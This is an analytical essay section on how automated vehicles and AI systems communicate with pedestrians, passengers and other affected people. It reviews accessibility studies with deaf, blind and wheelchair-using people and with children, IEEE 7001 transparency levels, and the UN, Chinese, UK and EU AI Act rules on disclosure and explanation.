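Speech can tell a blind pedestrian that a car is stopping. In a later workshop and virtual reality study by Colley and a different team, blind and low-vision people liked speech best, and "I'm stopping, you can cross" seemed to demand less mental effort than "Cross". The longer message still includes an instruction, though, and a wrong instruction is more dangerous for someone who cannot see whether the next lane is clear.

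### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) tested lights, words, symbols and speech as signals from an automated car, in virtual reality, with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. With no visual signal, people took 7.1 seconds on average to step into the road after the car began to slow down. A pulsing light cut this to 6.4 seconds, and a light with a word or symbol cut it to about 6. Speech made people feel safer but had no significant effect on when they crossed.

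Only nine of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear the speech, and none of the four who used British Sign Language could reliably make out the words. One of these four heard nothing while crossing but heard the message when the researchers replayed it through a headset afterwards, perhaps because crossing had taken up all their attention.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing group looked at the car for 5.0 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for the hearing group. They may have been more cautious because they could not rely on sound. But they were also 20 years older on average, which could explain some of the difference.

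A second experiment added street noise. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) compared a bell, speech and ordinary vehicle sounds with 25 hearing people and 11 who were deaf or hard of hearing. The car always showed a light and text as well. On a scale from −2 to +2, hearing people rated the version with speech 1.16 for usefulness, and deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated it 0.00.

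In the noisier street, four of the 11 people heard only the bell, three heard only the speech, two heard both, and two heard neither. Three people's hearing aids had filtered out the bell as background noise. Either sound alone would have missed about half of this group.

Some participants caught only part of the spoken message. Someone who hears "stop" instead of "I'm stopped" will probably wait, which is safe, but someone who hears only the end of "Don't walk" could step in front of a moving car. Designers should choose messages that are still safe when people hear only a fragment. This is harder with the longer messages that seem to suit blind people, because there is more to miss.

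Deaf passengers can read the screen, but they may lose contact with the operator when a trip goes wrong, because support staff often speak through the car's speakers. Waymo also offers text chat, which suits deaf passengers better. Staff who get no spoken answer should try a message on the screen before concluding that a passenger is asleep or ill.

### Spoken information during the ride

Blind passengers lose more than sighted ones when a taxi has no driver. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which blind and low-vision users of services such as Uber said they liked drivers to tell them about landmarks on the way and about doors and obstacles at the destination, and would ask if the driver didn't.

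A blind rider may also struggle to find the car, because she cannot see the identifier on Waymo's roof display. A sound that she triggers from her phone could guide her to the door and would be brief enough to disturb few other people.

Colley and colleagues studied how much information an automated car should give its passengers by playing videos of a six-minute ride to 35 people, 12 of whom had impaired vision. The sparsest version had only safety-related sounds, such as signals for the start and end of the trip. The middle version added information about the car's manoeuvres and the route, including the reason for a detour. The fullest version also described statues along the way and the surroundings on arrival.

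Trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 with the sparsest version, 3.97 with the middle one and 3.94 with the fullest. People with impaired vision rated the fullest version as less practical than the middle one. The fullest version combined sightseeing information with a description of which side of the car was clear for getting out, so the lower rating does not show that both are dispensable. One participant with impaired vision wanted to switch off the sightseeing information, while another, who was blind, singled out the information on arrival. The study used videos, so nobody had to find a door or step onto an unfamiliar pavement, where the arrival information would matter most.

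### Wheelchairs, words and symbols

The 2019 review rated signals near the bottom of a car as unsuitable for people in wheelchairs, because railings or tall grass could hide them. Only seven of the 19 purely visual designs passed this test. *Views from the Wheelchair* (Asha, Smith and colleagues, 2020) is a preliminary design study of alternatives, including changes to the wheelchair and signals on the street. A signal on a lamp post could be at a convenient height and serve every automated car, but the city would have to install it. The follow-up study, *Co-Designing Interactions between Pedestrians in Wheelchairs and Autonomous Vehicles* (Asha, Smith and colleagues, 2021), involved only one powered-wheelchair user, who was also one of the researchers, so it can suggest ideas but not show how well they work for other people.

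A wheelchair user inside a stalled car may understand the message but be unable to follow it. If the on-screen advice is to get out, she needs to know whether there is a dropped kerb and whether someone is coming to help.

Some people can see a written signal but not understand it. Only eight of the 19 visual designs worked for people who could not read or did not know the language. A passenger can choose the language of her screen, but the car cannot detect which languages the people on the pavement read. Text can also fail deaf people, because English is not the preferred language of some who sign, as a participant in the first experiment by Xu and colleagues pointed out.

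Symbols avoid the language problem, but 14 of the 32 people in that experiment thought they could be unclear, especially the standing figure that appeared while the car was slowing down. The same paper describes an online study by Haimerl and colleagues that included people with intellectual disabilities. In that study, sound alone did worse than visual signals alone or the two combined. Both results are reasons to give the same message in more than one form.

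### Children and early signals

Children who see a light may use it differently from adults. In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024), Elizabeth O'Neal, Jodie Plumert and colleagues asked adults and children aged 8 to 12 to cross one lane in a simulator. When the car yielded, it braked gradually or abruptly. A light on its roof turned from red to green early or late, and some participants saw no light.

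The University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes* (2024) reports on a study of nearly 100 children. Those who saw a light come on before the car stopped entered the road 1.5 seconds sooner on average than those who saw it come on when the car had stopped. Plumert says the children seemed to treat the later light "like a walk light" and waited for it. The team recommends that signals come on only once the car has stopped.

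Children who saw no light also tended to cross before the car had stopped, relying on its gradual braking. This complicates the case for communicating through movement, because early braking helps adults see that a car will yield but may lead a child to step into the road while the car is still moving.

*Effects of a frontal brake light on (automated) vehicles on children's willingness* (2023) tested a lamp on the front of a car that lights up when the car brakes. Children aged 6 to 12 watched videos of a car approaching at 30 km/h and showed at five distances whether they would cross. When the car braked, children were more willing to cross if it had the lamp. When the car kept its speed and the lamp stayed dark, they were less willing to cross than children who saw cars without the lamp.

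The lamp mattered most when braking began 55 m away rather than 32 m. Braking evenly to stop beside the child would take only 0.6 m/s² from 55 m, compared with 1.1 m/s² from 32 m. Such gentle braking is presumably hard to see, so the lamp gave the children more information. They still took the car's distance and the start of braking into account, as adults had in earlier studies. But the experiment measured willingness to cross, which is a benefit only if the car stops, and the Iowa team treated much the same effect as a danger.

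### Noise and carried devices

Sounds also reach people who do not need them. According to the noise study by Xu and colleagues, transport noise is already among Europe's three biggest environmental threats to health, and it exposes more than 20% of Europeans to harmful levels. The bell and the voice in their experiment averaged about 65 decibels at 2 m. Ten equally loud sources are 10 decibels louder than one, so ten cars sounding at once at that distance would produce about 75 decibels, more than the 70 in the experiment's noisier street.

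Real cars would be more spread out, but a blind pedestrian would still have to work out which one had played "I'm stopped". The messages could also drown out the tyre and engine sounds she relies on. An operator can reduce the noise by having a car play the message only when it has stopped for someone, but the car would then be silent for anyone it failed to detect.

Devices that pedestrians carry avoid the noise. *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* describes phone apps that combined guidance with vibration and made people watching videos of traffic more willing to cross. It also mentions a vibrating wristband. In *Designing Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Asha studied how cars could communicate directly with pedestrians who wear hearing aids.

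A pedestrian who receives messages through a personal device has to obtain it, charge it and remember to carry it. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that roughly four in five people who would benefit from a hearing aid do not use one, so messages sent to hearing aids would not reach them. Phones can fail too, and one respondent to Soldouz and Habib's survey complained that phone technology "crashes often". An operator might also blame a pedestrian for leaving her device at home. It seems fair to offer such devices to people who want them, but not to make a bystander's safety depend on equipment that other pedestrians do not need.

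### Does the duty include equal access?

One could hold that an operator owes the public a reasonable signal, and that making it accessible to everyone is a further duty. The risk argument suggests that access is part of the original duty:

1. An operator owes affordable safety information to each person it puts at risk.
2. A signal that someone cannot perceive gives her no information.
3. An operator that provides only a visual signal has therefore not given a blind pedestrian what it owes her.

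The right that Hansson describes, not to be put at risk by others, belongs to each person. An operator might dispute the first premise by saying that it owes the information to the public as a whole, but warning a person's neighbours does not make up for exposing her to a risk without warning. The limit on cost still applies, so she cannot demand an alternative that exceeds it.

A blind pedestrian's main complaint does not depend on what information other people get. Switching off the display for everyone would remove the inequality but leave her uninformed. Inequality becomes a separate problem if the display changes how the cars drive. For example, if sighted pedestrians start crossing sooner because of the display, the operator might shorten the time its cars wait, giving her less time to cross than before.

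People can have equal access through different signals. Under the universal design principles, designers should provide the same means of use where possible and an equivalent one where not. A reasonable test of equivalence is whether people can make the same decision equally safely. For example, a blind pedestrian needs to know that the car will stay stopped, but she does not need a description of the pulsing light.

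The substitution argument handles these cases less well. It gives blind passengers a strong claim, because drivers used to describe the surroundings to them, but it gives blind pedestrians hardly any claim to a replacement for a driver's wave, since they could never see one. An operator has good reason not to rely on this argument alone, because it would then owe blind pedestrians the least on the grounds that traffic had already excluded them.

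### A signal that helps most people and misleads a few

A signal usually leaves people it does not reach no worse off than before, but it may harm people it misleads. The front brake lamp could fail to reach some people and mislead others. Researchers at TU Graz reconstructed accidents at junctions and estimated that such lamps would have prevented up to 17% of the collisions, but the lamps might also lead a few children to step out too soon.

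It is better to judge the lamps by whether they make children safer overall, counting those in cars as well as those on foot, than by whether they reduce total injuries. Total injuries could fall while adults gained safety at children's expense, which is the kind of trade Hansson objects to. If the lamps prevent ten injuries to children for each one they cause, children have good reason to accept them, even though nobody knows in advance which child the lamps will mislead. If adults get all the benefit and children bear all the extra risk, the operator should change the signal or stop using it.

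The early green light is harder to defend, because its main benefit is time. If it saves 1.5 seconds at each crossing, someone who meets ten such cars a day would save about an hour and a half a year. If one early start in a million ends in a collision, a child who starts early ten times a day has about a 1 in 270 chance of being hit within a year. The time saved clearly does not justify that risk. If the figure is one in a billion, her chance is about 1 in 270,000, and the risk and benefit are much closer to balanced. An operator that does not know the rate should turn on the light only after the car has stopped, since a second or two of delay is a small burden for everyone else.

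## What standards and laws require

Written rules offer an operator little help in deciding when to turn on its yielding light. Outsiders must be able to check whether an operator has met a duty to inform, so a usable rule specifies who must learn what, by when, and how an inspector can verify that they did. Existing rules do this fairly well for the fact that a machine is involved, but hardly at all for what the machine is about to do.

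### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary transparency standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers autonomous systems from vehicles to chatbots. It aims to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2022). The standard is free to read (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE 7001-2021*), so passengers and campaigners could check an operator's score themselves.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft on which the standard is based. The draft grades a system separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For each level, the assessor decides only whether the required feature is present.

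The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. A false "all is well" would therefore not count as transparency, and neither would a reason with no content.

The levels for users do not build on one another, so a designer can provide the level 3 feature without the level 2 feature. The first level for the public comes from Walsh's red flag proposal that machines should identify themselves. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since it may record people nearby. The table shows how Waymo's Ojai van scores against the draft's levels for robots, whose wording may differ from that of the published levels.

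| Group and level | What the level requires | Waymo's Ojai van |
|---|---|---|
| Users, 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Probably met, if Waymo's help pages count as a manual |
| Users, 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Apparently not met, because the live map shows only the current ride |
| Users, 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | Not met, because the screen offers some reasons but the assistant has no driving data |
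| Users, 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | Doubtful, because any answer would come from the assistant and not from the software that drives |
| Public, 1 | The system is hard to mistake for anything else and identifies itself | Mostly met, through the sensors, the company's name and the empty seat |
| Public, 2 | Information about data, such as cues showing where the sensors are | Probably met, through the visible sensors and a published privacy policy |

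The van scores about 1 for users and 2 for the public. The score for users seems harsh, because a screen that reads "yielding to pedestrians" during a stop may be more useful than a button that few passengers would press. But the screen doesn't let a passenger ask about a swerve two minutes ago, as a level 3 system would.

The score for the public seems generous. A van that braked late and hard and pulled away from crossings without warning would get the same 2, as long as it had the same sensors, branding and privacy policy. Waymo's recorded message that a car is "planning to move but need[s] more space" also adds nothing to the score, although it is one of the most useful things a pedestrian could hear.

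Neither scale includes a level for explaining what the system will do next. Level 3 for users covers what the robot has already done, and level 4 covers hypothetical situations. IEEE says the principle behind the standard is that people should always be able to understand why a system "behaved the way it did". That helps accident investigators, but a pedestrian has to decide what to do before the system acts.

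The standard also puts bystanders in the same group as the general public. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes this group as wanting to know about AI systems and how they function. Winfield and colleagues recommend documentaries, panel debates and science cafés for this group. These would help a citizen decide whether robotaxis should be on her streets, but she needs different information when she is standing in front of one.

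In the standard's defence, its requirements have to work for toys and medical software as well as cars. Winfield and colleagues hoped that others would write more precise versions for particular fields, including autonomous vehicles. They also recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs. One of their worked examples, a fictional hospital cleaning robot, goes beyond the wording of the first public level because its lights and sounds show what it is doing at any time.

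The standard lets designers choose how to provide each feature. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* applied it to a service robot by giving people more and better information, supported by gestures and signs in the room. This freedom is sensible in a general standard, but a level shows only that a feature exists, not that anyone understood it. A system also complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robotaxi with a good manual and no outside identification could therefore comply, though Winfield and colleagues would consider it misleading to call a system compliant without giving its score for each group.

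### The United Nations regulation

Vehicle rules have more force, because a manufacturer may need approval before it can sell a car. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted an international regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation is still legally a draft. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. The forum also adopted a companion Global Technical Regulation, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The American road safety agency NHTSA had invited public comments on that text in its *Proposal for a New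 United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The UN regulation works very differently from IEEE's checklist. Japan's representative explained that the regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in service and a *safety case* (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

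A safety case can address questions that a checklist misses. A manufacturer could present trials showing that pedestrians understand its car's early braking, and the authority could ask what happens in rain or when two people are waiting. But another manufacturer could make an equally good case for a pulsing light. If the authority accepts both, pedestrians have to learn two codes even though neither company has done anything wrong.

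The UN has been slower to agree on signals on the outside of automated vehicles than on other matters. By June 2026, expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to adapt 88 existing vehicle regulations to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*. They had finished their work on user roles and passenger monitoring, but marker lamps were still an open task. In October, Japan submitted survey results from four countries in which about 70% of respondents wanted cars to show on the outside whether they were in automated or manual mode, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

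### China and the United Kingdom

China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, came out on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the UN said the national rules were based on the draft global text, with more detailed provisions.

According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the car must clearly signal when the system switches on and off. Manufacturers must also tell users about the system's limits and their own responsibilities, through channels such as dashboards and websites. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also lists user manuals. An inspector can easily check these requirements by reading the manual and watching the dashboard.

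These duties fit a Level 3 driver better than a robotaxi passenger. The passengers stranded in Wuhan could have read a perfect account of the system's limits and still not known whether anyone was coming to help. TechNode notes that the standard also covers remote assistance, which is more relevant to their situation.

The most interesting provision for people outside the car is in *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), the recommended standard that the new one replaces. It required an active system to drive in line with other road users' reasonable expectations. This is close to a legal duty to move predictably, and it would count against a car that brakes only at the last moment. Compliance is harder to check than the presence of a lamp, but an authority could show pedestrians films of the car approaching a crossing and record when they realise that it will stop.

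Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers advertising in more detail than signals. It makes it an offence for companies to market a car as self-driving if it has not been authorised as such, or to confuse drivers about whether they must watch the road. An authorised car that may hand control back must give the person in charge a *transition demand*, a request to take over within a set time. Companies running passenger services must publish reports on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. As of 2025, the government planned to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027.

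The Act does not specifically require an outside signal. It requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the Chinese standard uses a similar comparison. One could argue that an automated car must therefore make its intentions clear, as a careful driver does. But if an authority measures safety by crashes alone, a car can pass even if pedestrians cannot tell what it is about to do. The Act also allows ministers to require local authorities to supply data on traffic restrictions, such as lane closures, for automated vehicles to use. It has no similar provision for telling pedestrians why a car has stopped.

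### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law, under which the European Commission (2022) set separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The Act matters more for people who deal with chatbots, agencies and hospitals. Article 50 requires that people be told AI is involved, and Article 86 gives some of them a right to an explanation of a decision.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* divides it into four duties, which cover AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes. Under the first, providers must design systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. People must receive the information by their first interaction or exposure, and it must meet accessibility rules, as Addleshaw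 Goddard notes, so a notice that a blind user cannot perceive may not be enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before the obligations took effect, and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are not binding but should influence how national authorities enforce the obligations.

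The voice assistant in Waymo's vans shows the limits of such a notice. If the company offered it in Europe, Article 50 would ensure that passengers knew they were talking to a machine, which most would have guessed. They might still not learn that it has no data about the driving.

Article 86 is more demanding. It lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This puts part of Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation into legal form. Article 86 also covers decisions that an official signs, whereas the strongest explanation rights in EU data protection law concern fully automated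 decisions.

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The article is in the part of the Act that began to apply in August 2026. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main rules for that category. Under the Commission's timeline, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding benefit claims. If a claimant relies on Article 86 before then, the agency will probably dispute that it applies.

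### A patient, a claimant and an email

The table shows what the affected person would learn under the AI Act in three hypothetical cases. In the first, a hospital's software reads a patient's scan and a radiologist signs the report. In the second, a benefits agency uses an AI system to assess a claim and refuses the claim. In the third, a plumber gets an email from a customer's software agent, which is arranging a repair and can send messages without the customer approving each one.

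| Person | What she learns | When | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Nothing under either article | Never | No |
| Claimant | That the agency uses high-risk AI and, if she asks, its role and the main elements of the decision | Notice of its use, then an explanation after the refusal, probably not reliably before December 2027 | Yes, if she can still appeal |
| Plumber | That she is dealing with an AI system | By the first email, since August 2026 | A little |

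The patient does not interact with the software, so the first duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not protect her. Article 86 doesn't either, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Software that reads scans is normally classed as high-risk under a different part of the Act, because it is a medical device. Ropes & Gray gives August 2028 as the new date for the rules on products such as robot-assisted surgical devices. Even after those rules apply, most of the information will go to the hospital. National laws on patients' rights may entitle her to more.

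A patient in the same hospital who types her symptoms into an automated emergency triage service has a stronger position under the Act than the first patient, because she deals with the system directly and Annex III lists emergency triage. This difference follows the structure of the Act more than either patient's needs, since a missed tumour could harm the first patient as badly as a wrong place in the queue could harm the second.

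A notice that AI had read the scan would not help the first patient much either. Because the notice would be the same for a clear scan and a doubtful one, she would learn about the hospital's methods but nothing about her own result. "The software and the radiologist disagreed, so a second radiologist is checking" would give her information about her own case and a reason to expect another call. A plain explanation of how to ask for another reading would also help her.

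The claimant gains the most. If the agency explains that it refused her claim because the system counted a one-off payment as monthly income, she can send her bank statements and ask an official to correct the mistake. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. If she has 30 days to appeal and the agency answers after 40, the explanation can satisfy the article and still arrive too late for her to use. She would do better to appeal first and add her reasons later, if the procedure allows it.

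Some harmful automation may also fall outside the Act. The Australian system that spread each claimant's income evenly over the year followed a simple rule that people had written. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out such rules, so a European agency that copied the method might owe no explanation under Article 86. Data protection law or ordinary administrative law might fill the gap, but making the duty depend on how complex the software is seems to defeat its purpose, because claimants need an explanation just as much when the software is simple.

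Article 50 requires the company behind the agent to ensure the plumber learns that an AI system wrote to her, if the company intended the agent to deal directly with people. The customer has no such duty. If the agent had only drafted the email and the customer had sent it, the plumber would probably not learn that an AI system was involved. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, but in a machine-readable form, so she would not see the mark in her inbox.

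The disclosure has some value. She knows that a friendly tone is no sign of the customer's mood, and she may put the price in writing more carefully. But to decide whether to keep Thursday afternoon free, she needs to know whether the agent can commit the customer to a price, whether a human will see her reply, and what the agent will do if she doesn't answer by noon, which may be to book someone else. "I am an AI assistant" would satisfy Article 50 without answering any of these questions. She could act in time if the agent told her, "I will offer the job to another plumber at noon."

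### Why the rules rarely cover intention

The plumber and the pedestrian can both find out that they are dealing with a machine, but neither has a right to know what it will do next. The proposed American and Chinese rules for marker lamps also cover only whether the system is driving.

Lawmakers have understandable reasons for requiring notice that a system is a machine but not notice of what it plans to do. A system's plans can change within a second, and a company that must announce them may face a legal claim whenever it changes them for a good reason. For example, a car that has signalled that it will move off should still remain stopped if a child runs out. A notice that the system is a machine stays true for the whole encounter, so an inspector can check it once.

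Vehicle law already contains rules on signalling intention. Indicators show that a driver means to turn. Under the UN's long-standing lighting rules, a reversing lamp serves partly to warn people that a car is about to reverse, and it lights only when reverse gear is engaged. Nobody treats the lamp as a promise that the car will move. These rules include no equivalent lamp for a car about to drive forwards from a standstill, the movement that threatens a pedestrian standing in front of it. This gap mattered less when cars had human drivers, whose faces could give the pedestrian some warning.

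Such a signal would be harder to test than a label, but it could be tested. Suppose a regulator required a warning before a stopped car moves off and allowed one missed warning in 10,000 departures. To be 95% confident that a system meets this limit, the regulator would have to observe about 30,000 departures without a missed warning. An inspector watching one departure a minute would need 500 hours, but a fleet with half a million rides a week and ten such departures per ride would produce that many in about an hour.

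This supports monitoring cars in service, as the UN regulation requires, alongside a common rule on what the signal means. The regulator should compare a sample of the company's records with video from outside the car, since a software fault could affect both the warning and the record of it. The video would also show whether pedestrians stayed on the kerb when the warning came on.
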